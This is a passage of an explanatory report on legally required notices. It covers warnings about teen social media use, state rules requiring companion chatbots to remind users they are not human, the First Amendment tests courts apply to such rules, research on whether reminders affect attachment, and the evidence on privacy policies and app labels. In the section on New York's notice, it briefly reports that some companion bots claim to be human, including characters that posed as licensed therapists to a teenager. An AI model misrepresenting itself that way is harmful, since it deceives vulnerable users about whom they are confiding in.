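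The wording of a warning can make a small difference. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that appeared on a gambling website after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. A plain message led 0.67 percent of gamblers to stop. A longer message with information on how few people play that long led 1.39 percent to stop.

Delays seem to reduce social media use more than messages do. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening apps such as Instagram and then asks whether they still want to. Users gave up on 36 percent of their attempts to open those apps. In a follow-up experiment, the wait and the chance to back out reduced use, but a message encouraging reflection did not. These users had chosen to install the app, so they probably wanted to cut down, which many teenagers don't.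 If the finding also holds for teenagers, California's 30-second warning might reduce use mainly by delaying access. That would help NetChoice argue that the law burdens access to speech more than it informs users.

A general warning would tell many teenagers little that is new. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 48 percent of teenagers said social media has a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 percent said the same about its effect on them. A notice that a user had been on the app past midnight four times that week might be harder to dismiss as someone else's problem, and Colorado's law would allow such a notice.

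Warnings could also work through parents. When Murthy called for labels, he cited a survey in which 76 percent of Latino parents said a Surgeon General's warning would prompt them to limit or monitor their children's use. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and parents would rarely see a notice that appears only on a teenager's phone. Minnesota's notice would reach parents who have their own accounts.

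No published trial appears to have tested any of the four states' warnings on teenagers using their own accounts. Such a trial could provide the evidence that Martínez found missing, especially if it compared the pop-up with the same information taught in school.

### The same warning on a general chatbot

Much of the Colorado ruling would apply to a law requiring a general-purpose chatbot, which teenagers use for homework and recipes, to warn them that long sessions may harm their mental health. The warning would not be an advertisement, and the company would have no economic motive to give it. Research on chatbots is newer than research on social media, so a company could more easily describe the warning as an opinion. The state could also still teach the subject in schools.

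The comparison with a newspaper depends on a platform carrying other people's speech. A chatbot composes its own replies, so *Moody*'s protection for selecting and arranging posts does not directly apply. A chatbot company might argue that training a model involves similar editorial choices, but that question is unsettled. The strip-club comparison from *Free Speech Coalition* is also easier to make when customers pay a monthly fee for the service itself.

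The company could lose the newspaper comparison and still win, because Martínez's main ground was the nature of the notice. A state could weaken that ground by writing the notice itself and limiting it to a documented fault in the particular product, such as a tendency to give unsafe advice late in long conversations. Such a notice would be much more like the warning about flammable newspaper than Colorado's is.

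## Reminders that a companion chatbot is not human

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, act as a friend, partner or confidant and remember earlier conversations. New York's law on these chatbots took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's in January 2026, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025). Most bot laws are meant to correct the mistaken belief that a bot is human. These two also require operators to keep reminding people who may have known the chatbot was not human when they downloaded the app.

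### The duties in New York and California

New York's law covers AI companions, meaning systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires that a system remember past conversations to personalize new ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must tell every user, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is due at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

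An earlier New York bill would have added, in capitals, that the companion "IS UNABLE TO FEEL HUMAN EMOTION". The enacted text, New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), omits that statement, but some later accounts of the law still quote it.

California's definition is broader. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which arguably includes a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Both states exempt bots that only do customer service, so the shoe shop's Emma is not a companion. California's notices depend on the user:

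1. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion is human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is not.
2. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is AI. At least every three hours of a continuing interaction, it must also remind the minor to take a break and that the companion is not human.
3. The operator must tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

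Both states also require a protocol for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation of California's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But if reminders have little effect, a plaintiff will struggle to prove that a missing reminder caused the injury.

An earlier version of SB 243 required the first notice and the three-hour reminder for every user, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version requires the reminders only for known minors, and whether adults must get a notice depends on the "reasonable person" test. The earlier version would have been simpler to follow. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't specify how to apply the test, and suggests that companies may want to give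 the notice even if they think most users know the chatbot isn't human.

Neither law defines a continuing interaction, so a New Yorker who chats for 20 minutes six times a day will see the first notice daily but may never see the three-hour reminder. California's reminder also won't reach teenagers who lie about their age. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI have barred minors from their chatbots, so any who remain are probably posing as adults.

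### How other states changed the design

By June 2026, eleven states had chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives their reminder intervals:

| Who gets reminders, and how often | States |
|---|---|
| All users, every three hours | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Minors only, every three hours | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
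| Adults every three hours, minors every hour | Connecticut, Washington |

Arizona's governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill that month, and Hawaii's legislature had sent one to its governor. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026)). No state appears to have published evidence for requiring reminders every three hours rather than every hour, or for treating adults and minors differently.

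Some states have added rules about how the bot behaves. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as romantic role-play or requests for gifts to keep the relationship going. A New York bill from early 2026 would have stopped chatbots from using personal pronouns or expressing opinions with minors, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026).

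California went further on September 10, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *Senate Bill No. 1119* (California Legislature, 2026) also amends the section of the state code that contains SB 243's reminder requirements. A time limit enforces the break that a reminder only suggests, but it also restricts access to speech and so carries more First Amendment risk.

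### Whether a chatbot's output is speech, and whose

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to characters on its app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' First Amendment rights.

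Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (quoted in Thayer, 2026, *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*). She drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which questioned whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves decisions about content to an AI. Conway ruled at an early stage, and the case later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question.

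Critics of the ruling base their case on people's rights and don't claim that software has any. *Same old playbook, new target*, from the free speech group FIRE, argues that the rights belong to the developers who design a chatbot and the users who write the prompts. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, compares developers to editors because they choose the training data, the model's objectives and its limits. He also relies on the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the reader's rights, so it didn't need to decide whether the foreign publisher had any.

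Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, thinks chatbots have much weaker protection. He notes that the majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behavior, and he sees a chatbot as closer to a tool than a speaker. He also says a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. That comparison weakens his case, because the state could hardly dictate what goes in a diary. Barthold and FIRE have the stronger argument against laws that forbid chatbots to discuss a topic, because a state with that power could control much of what people read.

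A required notice is different because it blocks nothing. Even if a companion's replies are not speech, a law requiring the notice compels speech, because the company has to publish the sentence "You are not communicating with a human." The answer to Conway's question mainly affects which test a court applies. If the replies are just the workings of a product, the notice resembles a product label, and Zauderer review fits well. If the replies are protected like a novel, the company can argue that the state is interrupting a creative work, much as satirists successfully argued against California's parody labels.

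### "Not human"

Barthold concedes that a chatbot required to say "I am not a human" is making a factual and uncontroversial statement. But he argues that strict scrutiny applies because conversation with a companion chatbot is not commercial speech, even if the user pays for it.

The state's best reply comes from the Colorado social media case, *NetChoice v. Weiser*, where the judge looked at the required notice rather than at what the platform usually publishes. That approach hurt Colorado because its notice concerned a wide public debate, but it should help New York, whose notice tells customers one fact about the service they are using. The Second Circuit's readiness to apply Zauderer review also helps New York. California faces a less favorable appeals court, but it requires its first notice only when a reasonable person would be misled, so the notice fits even the narrow reading of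 Zauderer as a test for rules against deception.

New York's notice covers every user, so an operator could object that nobody who downloads an AI companion app thinks it is a person. Barthold thinks even children know it isn't. The state could answer that the bots sometimes claim to be human, and a short notice clearly serves a purpose when it contradicts that claim. According to Thayer, Setzer had talked to characters posing as "licensed CBT therapists".

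The reminder three hours later is harder to justify than the first notice. The user hasn't forgotten that the chatbot is an AI, so the state needs some purpose other than telling them again. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, suggested one in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025). He accepted that "you know it's an AI", but said that people start treating it like a human anyway and that the reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

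Bores's reasoning may be enough under a lenient version of Zauderer review. If a court applied the Central Hudson test instead, New York would have to show that reminders reduce attachment, which is the psychological claim his reasoning depends on. The state would need much less evidence if the purpose were to counter bots that claim to be human.

Barthold also considers repeated notices unduly burdensome. He suggests one a week might be acceptable, but not one every chat or every hour, and compares repeated notices to Europe's cookie pop-ups. The objection is weak in court against New York's three-hour interval. One line in that time cannot drown out the operator's message, and neither state requires a large font or a long delay. The objection is stronger when a user is writing an interactive story with the bot, because the notice breaks the fiction. An operator could reduce that problem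 by putting the notice outside the character's lines.

### "Take a break" and "not suitable for some minors"

Telling users to "take a break" is advice, which Barthold calls the government's viewpoint. It does not look purely factual, so California probably cannot rely on Zauderer review to defend it. The requirement would have to pass at least the Central Hudson test and perhaps strict scrutiny. "You have been chatting for three hours" would be much safer, and users could still conclude that they should take a break. If a court rejected the advice, the rest of SB 243 could survive because the law has a severability clause.

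The notice that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" falls between a fact and an opinion. The claim is so weak that it is hard to call false. Like Texas's warning about food additives, it does not identify the danger or who faces it. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit also rejected a California requirement to put an "18" sticker on violent video games. The court had struck down the ban on selling the games to minors, so the sticker no longer conveyed a fact.

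California's required sentence is milder than that sticker, and some operators have weak grounds to challenge it. A company that bars everyone under 18 has already decided that its product is unsuitable for at least some of them. An operator that designs a companion for teenagers would have a stronger objection, especially if it had evidence that the product was safe.

### Why nobody has sued over the reminders

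No one appears to have challenged the disclosure duties in any state's companion law. As Foster describes it, NetChoice's suit over New York's social media warnings does not challenge the companion notices, although the state's companion law had been in force for a year when NetChoice sued.

Companies have little to gain from challenging the notice requirement in court. The notice is cheap, and a company that sued would have to defend its product in public while parents testified about children who had died. OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119, a much more demanding law. Barthold points to other duties that are more likely to be challenged, including SB 243's crisis referrals. He thinks a referral could survive even strict scrutiny, because it serves a compelling interest and reaches someone at the moment of need. But he expects the threat of private lawsuits to lead companies to make referrals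 at odd moments. He also objects that the law pushes bots to cut off conversations with people who want to talk.

### Attachment among people who know

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private.

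In a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that legislators have misunderstood this kind of attachment. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions are not human but become attached anyway. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarizes the article in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

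People respond to how a companion chatbot behaves. It answers at once, remembers what they told it and never seems bored. Knowing that software produces this behavior doesn't make it less pleasant, just as knowing that a film's characters are invented doesn't stop people from crying over them. Some people also confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip at school. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener, so knowing what the reminder tells them can add to their attachment.

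Gale Lucas and colleagues tested the point about confiding in 2014. They had 239 adults talk about their feelings to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some were told that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a person did. Those who thought it was a computer were less afraid of revealing themselves and showed sadness more openly. The experiment covered only a single interview, so it does not show that people grow attached to a machine they confide in.

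Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders can do harm. Some users are sad that the companion who comforts them is not a person, and a reminder may make an isolated user feel more alone. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo raises the more serious possibility that telling vulnerable users they cannot reach their companion in this reality could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join it. One young person who died had expressed such a wish in a final message. That case shows that someone can have this idea, but not that a reminder prompted it.

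The two criticisms somewhat conflict. If users already know that the companion is a machine, a reminder tells them nothing new, which makes it less likely to help but also less likely to hurt. It can cause distress only if bringing a known fact to mind changes how people feel, and in that case it might also weaken their attachment, as Bores hopes. The article does not measure either effect. It does not oppose all reminders, and it calls for research on their wording and timing.

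The argument about timing is persuasive even without a trial, because reminders sent on a fixed schedule arrive whether the user is discussing a recipe or a bereavement. New York's law lets an operator send a reminder early but not skip one that falls at a bad moment.

In 2022, Laestadius and colleagues analyzed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and found that some users felt the bot had needs and emotions that they had to look after. These users already accept that the bot is not human, but they may need to be told something else. The sentence New York dropped, that the companion cannot feel human emotion, would address their belief directly. It would also be harder to defend in court than "not human", because philosophers and scientists disagree about whether AI systems could have feelings of some kind.

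### Experiments on labels and companions

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 people chat online about either their emotions or plain facts. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, though it was always a person. Talking about emotions made people feel better than talking about facts did, and the benefit was about the same whichever partner they were told they had. Earlier experiments had found that an AI label made people feel less heard. One explanation is that these participants benefited from putting their feelings into words, which doesn't depend on who reads them.

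People's beliefs about a bot's motives can matter more. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, no motives or manipulative ones, then had them talk to it for about half an hour. People told that it cared rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than the others did, although the bots were the same. So a statement about what a companion is like inside can change how people see it. But participants heard the statement once, before they had any relationship with the bot, while a reminder reaches people who may have talked to the same companion for a year.

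In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. People with a stronger desire for company tended to see the bot as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects, good or bad, on their relationships with family and friends.

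This last result gives some support to Bores's theory, since a reminder might work by making the companion seem less humanlike. But the researchers did not control how humanlike people found the bot, so lonely people may have responded more strongly on both measures. They also did not vary reminders. A New York user who chatted for 10 minutes a day would get the daily notice but never the three-hour one.

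A larger trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Participants who chose to spend more time with it each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may cause loneliness, or lonely people may seek out a chatbot. Either way, a three-hour reminder is most likely to reach heavy users, who also seem to have the most to gain or lose from it.

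### A trial of the interval and the wording

A trial of the laws' design would have to recruit adults who often chat with a companion for more than three hours a day, since others would rarely see the reminder. It could assign them at random to six groups:

| Group | Message | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | Daily first notice only | None |
| B | Companion is not human | Three hours |
| C | Companion is not human | One hour |
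| D | Companion is not human and cannot feel human emotion | Three hours |
| E | Time spent chatting today, with a suggestion to take a break | Three hours |
| F | Blank screen that the user must dismiss | Three hours |

All six groups would get the first notice. Comparing B with A would test New York's reminder, and comparing C with B would test the shorter interval that Washington and Connecticut chose for minors. Group F would see a blank screen, because any pop-up interrupts a conversation. If the blank screen reduced use as much as B's message did, the reduction would be due to the interruption, and the state could no longer defend the notice as a way of informing anyone.

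The trial should last at least 12 weeks so that researchers can see whether warning fatigue sets in. They would measure hours of use, emotional dependence, loneliness and time spent with other people. They would also ask users about their mood shortly after some reminders, and at similar points in conversations without reminders, to detect the distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. Clinicians would need the power to stop the trial.

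Testing the effects of reminders requires many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 across six groups. A study the size of Guingrich and Graziano's, with about 90 people in each of two groups, could reliably detect only effects about twice as large. Detecting rare harms requires far more people. If reminders raised the share of users in serious distress from 1 to 1.5 percent, researchers would need roughly 7,700 people per group to detect the increase, so only an operator with many users could run that test.

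Differences between state laws allow a cheaper but less precise comparison. Once all the laws are in force, adults in Colorado will get reminders every three hours and adults in Oregon will not. Researchers with access to operators' records could compare how use changes in the two states. The comparison will fail if companies adopt one rule nationwide. Baker Botts suggests that national operators consider doing so, with Washington's hourly reminder for minors as the baseline.

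Minors would need a separate trial, with parental consent and closer supervision. Their results could differ from adults', and California requires the reminders only for minors.

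## Privacy notices

A privacy policy describes what personal data a company collects and what the company does with it. American privacy law relies heavily on these policies under a model called notice and choice. The company gives notice of its practices, and the customer chooses whether to deal with it on those terms.

McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* traces the online version of this model to the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) worried that new legislation would stifle the internet. A 1998 report for the agency found that 92 percent of American commercial websites collected data but only 14 percent gave comprehensive notice of their practices. The FTC encouraged companies to publish policies voluntarily and took action against those that broke their own. Since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal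 data to post a policy. Few companies run a separate site for California, so the rule reaches most of the country.

### Why companies rarely challenge privacy notices

A privacy policy states facts about the company's own practices in words the company chooses, unlike the scripted notice about abortion in NIFLA. Letting companies choose the words isn't always enough to save a disclosure law. A judge blocked a Colorado law that let platforms write their own notices about social media and health, because it made them give opinions on a public debate. But a shop that has to disclose how long it keeps customers' addresses isn't taking a side in a debate. The policy is also useful to companies, which can point to it when a customer complains.

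The closest thing to a court test of privacy notice rules was NetChoice's challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. Among other duties, the Act requires online businesses that children are likely to use to present their privacy information and terms concisely, prominently and in language suited to the children's age. In 2023 a trial judge blocked the whole law and found that the language requirement would probably fail even the Central Hudson test.

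The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) lifted the injunction on that requirement. The judges agreed that the requirement compels speech every time it applies, but thought that in many cases all or most of the speech would be "purely factual and non-controversial". The trial judge had not considered this because she assumed the provision mainly concerned social media companies' content-moderation policies. The appeals court kept the injunction on a separate duty to report on risks to children, which made companies give opinions about harmful content.

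The Ninth Circuit did not hold that the privacy-notice duty is constitutional, and a social media company could still object to simplifying its rules on posts. But NetChoice seems to have lost interest in challenging the duty. When NetChoice (2025) asked for a second injunction, its reply brief challenged several provisions individually, but not this one. The appeals court's second opinion, which Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) dates to March 12, 2026, does not list the notice duty among the provisions in dispute.

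Some opponents of the Act accept privacy notices. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California branch filed a brief against the risk reports, but the branch also writes that a law can require a company to disclose a plain fact, such as that it is monitoring a user's location. Privacy and First Amendment Law Professors (2023), a group that supported California, warned that the trial judge's reasoning endangered privacy laws going back half a century.

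The choice of test matters because under the Central Hudson test California would have to show that clearer policies help children or their parents, and the research on adults would make that hard to show.

### How few people open the terms

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the online behavior of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, which is more reliable than asking people what they read. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

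The finding undermines a common defense of fine print, which is that a minority of careful customers is enough to keep a company's terms fair. A shop with 10,000 customers would have 10 or 20 who opened the agreement and fewer who read it, so losing all of them would barely affect its business.

Findings about license agreements may not apply to privacy policies, because people may care more about their data than about software licenses. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, found no similar field study of privacy policies. The company's technical report found estimates of opening rates ranging from under 1 percent to about 20 percent across the two kinds of document.

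Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 people to join it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), they report that 74 percent skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about 30 minutes to read.

NameDrop's terms of service allowed it to share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) found that 98 percent of participants missed these clauses. Participants knew they were in a study and may have assumed that someone had checked the terms, although people probably assume the same about real websites. In a later study of 500 people aged 50 and over, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) found that 77.6 percent agreed to the policy without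 opening it.

### What it would cost to read them all

Skipping privacy policies is a sensible way to save time. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read, once a year, the policy of every website they visited. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, and a typical adult reads about 250 words a minute. McDonald and Cranor valued time at work at twice the average wage of $17.93 an hour, to include an employer's overhead, and time at home at a quarter of that wage.

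| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per policy | 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute | About 10 minutes |
| Time per person per year | 10 minutes × 1,462 websites | 244 hours |
| Cost of reading at work | 467 websites × 10 minutes × $35.86 an hour | $2,791 |
| Cost of reading at home | 995 websites × 10 minutes × $4.48 an hour | $743 |
| National cost per year | $3,534 × 221 million internet users | $781 billion |

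Reading privacy policies would have taken 40 minutes a day, more than half of the 72 minutes that Americans then spent online. The national cost of that time would have been three times the value of everything Americans bought online in 2007. These estimates cover only reading policies, not comparing them, and someone choosing between two shops by their privacy practices would have to read both policies.

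The estimate of 244 hours is rough, but no plausible correction would make reading every policy reasonable. McDonald and Cranor give a range of 181 to 304 hours, and they had to extrapolate the number of websites from monthly figures. The dollar figure is even weaker, because almost four-fifths of it comes from the third of websites that people visited at work. Skimming would take about 154 hours a year, based on an online study in which people took about 6.3 minutes to find one simple fact in a policy.

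### Simpler notices

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton (2016) tested whether a shorter and clearer notice helps, as it should if length is the problem. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book with Carl Schneider that privacy notices are useless, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting data, to reassure readers that they had not chosen the method to fit the result.

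Researchers created an online survey that claimed to support research on treatments for sexually transmitted diseases and asked about risky sexual behavior. Each respondent first saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy or, in the control group, a blank screen. Some versions followed recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, and others ignored them. The policy was alarming, and in its clearest version the researchers told people that they would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the format made no difference to what people understood, what they revealed or how satisfied they were with the policy.

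Respondents may not have believed that anyone could trace their answers to them, so even those who understood the policy would have had little reason to hold back. But that would not explain why the clearer versions failed to improve understanding.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Cognitive Economic Curves* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), had the opposite result. Economists at the FTC and three universities asked 300 people to accept or reject 36 privacy policies each, all for hypothetical apps. The screen listed five "red flags", such as the use of location data, and a policy counted as good if it contained at most two. In most rounds, correct choices improved the participant's chance of winning $8.

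People chose best when the policy was short and covered only the five relevant practices. Long-winded language made them accept more bad policies, while irrelevant details made them reject more good ones. The irrelevant details reduced overall accuracy more.

The two experiments are compatible. Bucher and colleagues told participants what to look for, gave them a reason to find it and made them scroll to the end. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had come to take a survey, and the policy delayed them. A clear format seems to help people who are already trying to read a policy, but it doesn't motivate people to read one. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019) also found that some formats improve understanding, including questions and answers, icons, and short notices at the right moment. The evidence for shorter text and simpler language was mixed.

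### Ratings and prompts at the moment of choice

Privacy information can change people's behavior when someone else has read the privacy policies for them. Janice Tsai, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Alessandro Acquisti invited people in Pittsburgh to shop with a search engine that displayed a privacy rating beside each result. Participants bought batteries and a sex toy from real merchants with their own credit cards. The researchers gave each participant $45 for the purchases and let them keep the change, so choosing a more private shop could cost them money.

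According to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), people who saw icons rating shops' privacy made 47.4 percent of their battery purchases from the high-privacy site, compared with 5.6 percent for people who saw no ratings. For purchases of a sex toy, the figures were 33.3 percent and zero. People who thought the same icons measured accessibility for disabled people bought batteries from the high-privacy site less often than those who knew what the icons meant, so the icons did not work just by drawing attention to a shop. In another part of the study, people paid an average of 59 cents more for batteries from shops with better privacy.

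The ratings were simple, appeared while people were choosing, and covered products that other shops also sold, all features that seemed to help food labels. Most privacy policies have none of these features. For example, a person whose friends all use one social network can't get the same service from a competitor with a better policy.

Apple's tracking prompt goes further by combining the notice with a choice. Since April 2021, an iPhone app that wants to track a user across other companies' apps and websites has had to show a prompt with the options "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Before that, apps could use the phone's advertising identifier unless the user found a setting to limit it. Flurry, an analytics company, estimated in 2022 that about a quarter of users worldwide agreed to tracking, although companies that counted differently reported higher shares. Meta expected the change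 to cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

This is a much larger effect than any study of a privacy policy has found, but the information doesn't explain all of it. Apple also changed the default for users who do nothing, and its software withholds the identifier from an app when the user refuses. The wording may matter too, since "track" sounds worse than "personalize". Apple is a private company and can choose that word without raising a First Amendment question, but if a state required every app to use it, the advertising industry would probably sue.

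### Whether app-store labels match the apps

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and Google introduced similar ones in 2022. The labels, which developers fill in themselves, use a standard format, like nutrition labels on food, to summarize the data an app collects.

Konrad Kollnig and colleagues (2022) compared the privacy labels of 1,759 iPhone apps with what the apps did. About 22 percent of the apps were labeled as collecting no data. Of those, 80 percent contained code from at least one tracking company, and 69 percent contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened. Some of these labels may still have complied with Apple's rules, which exempt certain data from disclosure. Kollnig and colleagues also found that many apps still collected details about the device that could help identify its owner after Apple began requiring apps to ask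 permission to track users.

Google's labels have similar problems. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for online privacy, compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in almost 80 percent. Mozilla checked only the companies' statements against each other, so it couldn't tell whether the label or the policy was wrong.

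Many errors are probably honest. Tianshi Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels and found that they misunderstood Apple's definitions and often didn't know what data the third-party code in their apps collected. A false label does more harm than an unread policy because it may lead people who care about privacy to choose the app. Food labels are easier to check because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a cereal. Researchers can watch data leave a phone, but they usually can't see what a company does with it afterwards.

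### What chatbot users believe about their conversations

People tell chatbots personal things they wouldn't tell an online shop, so misunderstanding how that information is used can harm them. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025) studied the privacy policies of six large American AI developers. All six appeared to train their models on customers' conversations by default, and some kept the conversations indefinitely. Readers often had to piece the rules together from several documents.

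Jabari Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it protects sessions with a licensed therapist. Participants also tended to treat the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that someone was accountable for it. The sample is too small to show how common these beliefs are, but the interviews suggest why a conventional privacy policy may fail, because people who feel they are talking to a therapist have no reason to look for the policy.

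A short notice next to the choice can fail too. In 2025 OpenAI let people who shared a ChatGPT conversation tick a box that made it discoverable by search engines. Journalists then found thousands of these conversations on Google, some about trauma or drug use, and OpenAI removed the option because people could too easily share things by accident. Some users had apparently ticked the box without understanding what it would do.

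The default setting matters as much for chatbots as for iPhone apps. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train models on their chats. Like Apple's prompt, the notice offered a choice, but the switch was already set to allow training. A user who clicked "Accept" without reading therefore agreed to training, whereas an iPhone user has to pick one of two answers.

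### Software that reads the policy

Users wouldn't need to spend 244 hours a year reading privacy policies if software read them instead. Engineers tried this around 2000 with P3P, a standard format in which websites could encode their privacy policies so that a browser could compare them with the user's preferences. Browsers supported it, but McDonald and Cranor observe that most users never heard of it. Many websites also encoded their policies incorrectly. Pedro Leon and colleagues found errors on about a third of the 33,139 sites they checked in 2010.

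Language models can read ordinary privacy policies, so they don't need the website's cooperation. Bolun Sun, Yifan Zhou and Haiyun Jiang (2025) built an AI agent that guides people through a website's policy and tested it with 100 participants. Those who used the agent averaged 2.6 out of 3 on comprehension questions, compared with 1.8 for those who read the policy without it. They also finished in 5.5 minutes instead of 15.8.

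That is a better result than redesigned notices usually produce, but the participants had been asked to study a policy. A person who never opens the policy may not open the agent either. The agent would help more if it ran without being asked, for example by warning a shopper only when a site does something unusual with data. It could then read every policy a person encounters on their behalf. It can't supply facts the company left out or detect that a policy is false. And someone who asks a chatbot about that chatbot's own privacy policy is relying on the same company for both the policy and the explanation of it.

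### Notices as promises

The main reply to the pessimists is that privacy policies work even if customers ignore them. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher quoted in AdExchanger's *FTC Probes Privacy Disclosure Efficacy*, thinks they don't suit users but do help regulators monitor companies. A company that breaks a published promise commits a deceptive practice, and the FTC can bring a case without proving that anyone read the policy.

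Flo Health, the maker of a popular period and pregnancy tracking app, promised to keep users' health data private. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal tested the app and found it was sending information to Facebook. According to the FTC's complaint, Flo had let Facebook, Google and other companies receive records of events in the app. One event was named "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN", which by itself revealed that the user was pregnant. Under a 2021 settlement, Flo had to obtain users' consent before sharing their health data, notify affected users and submit to an independent review. Only a few people at the newspaper and the FTC had to compare Flo's promise with its conduct to protect millions of users who had never read the promise.

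The weakness of this approach is that a company writes its own promises. If the shoe shop says it never shares the chats customers have with Emma and then sells them, the FTC has a simple case. But if it says it "may share information with partners", it can sell the same chats without breaking its promise. Marotta-Wurgler's *Understanding Privacy Policies* found that the average policy met only 39 percent of the guidelines the FTC issued in 2012, and that companies were less likely to include terms that cost them money or limited what they could do.

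Customers don't punish companies for vague privacy policies. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 people either vague or explicit policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's scanning of emails. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the wording made no measurable difference. Many people found the practices intrusive but believed they had agreed to them either way. A company therefore gains little trust by describing an unpopular practice plainly, and it gives regulators more to hold it to.

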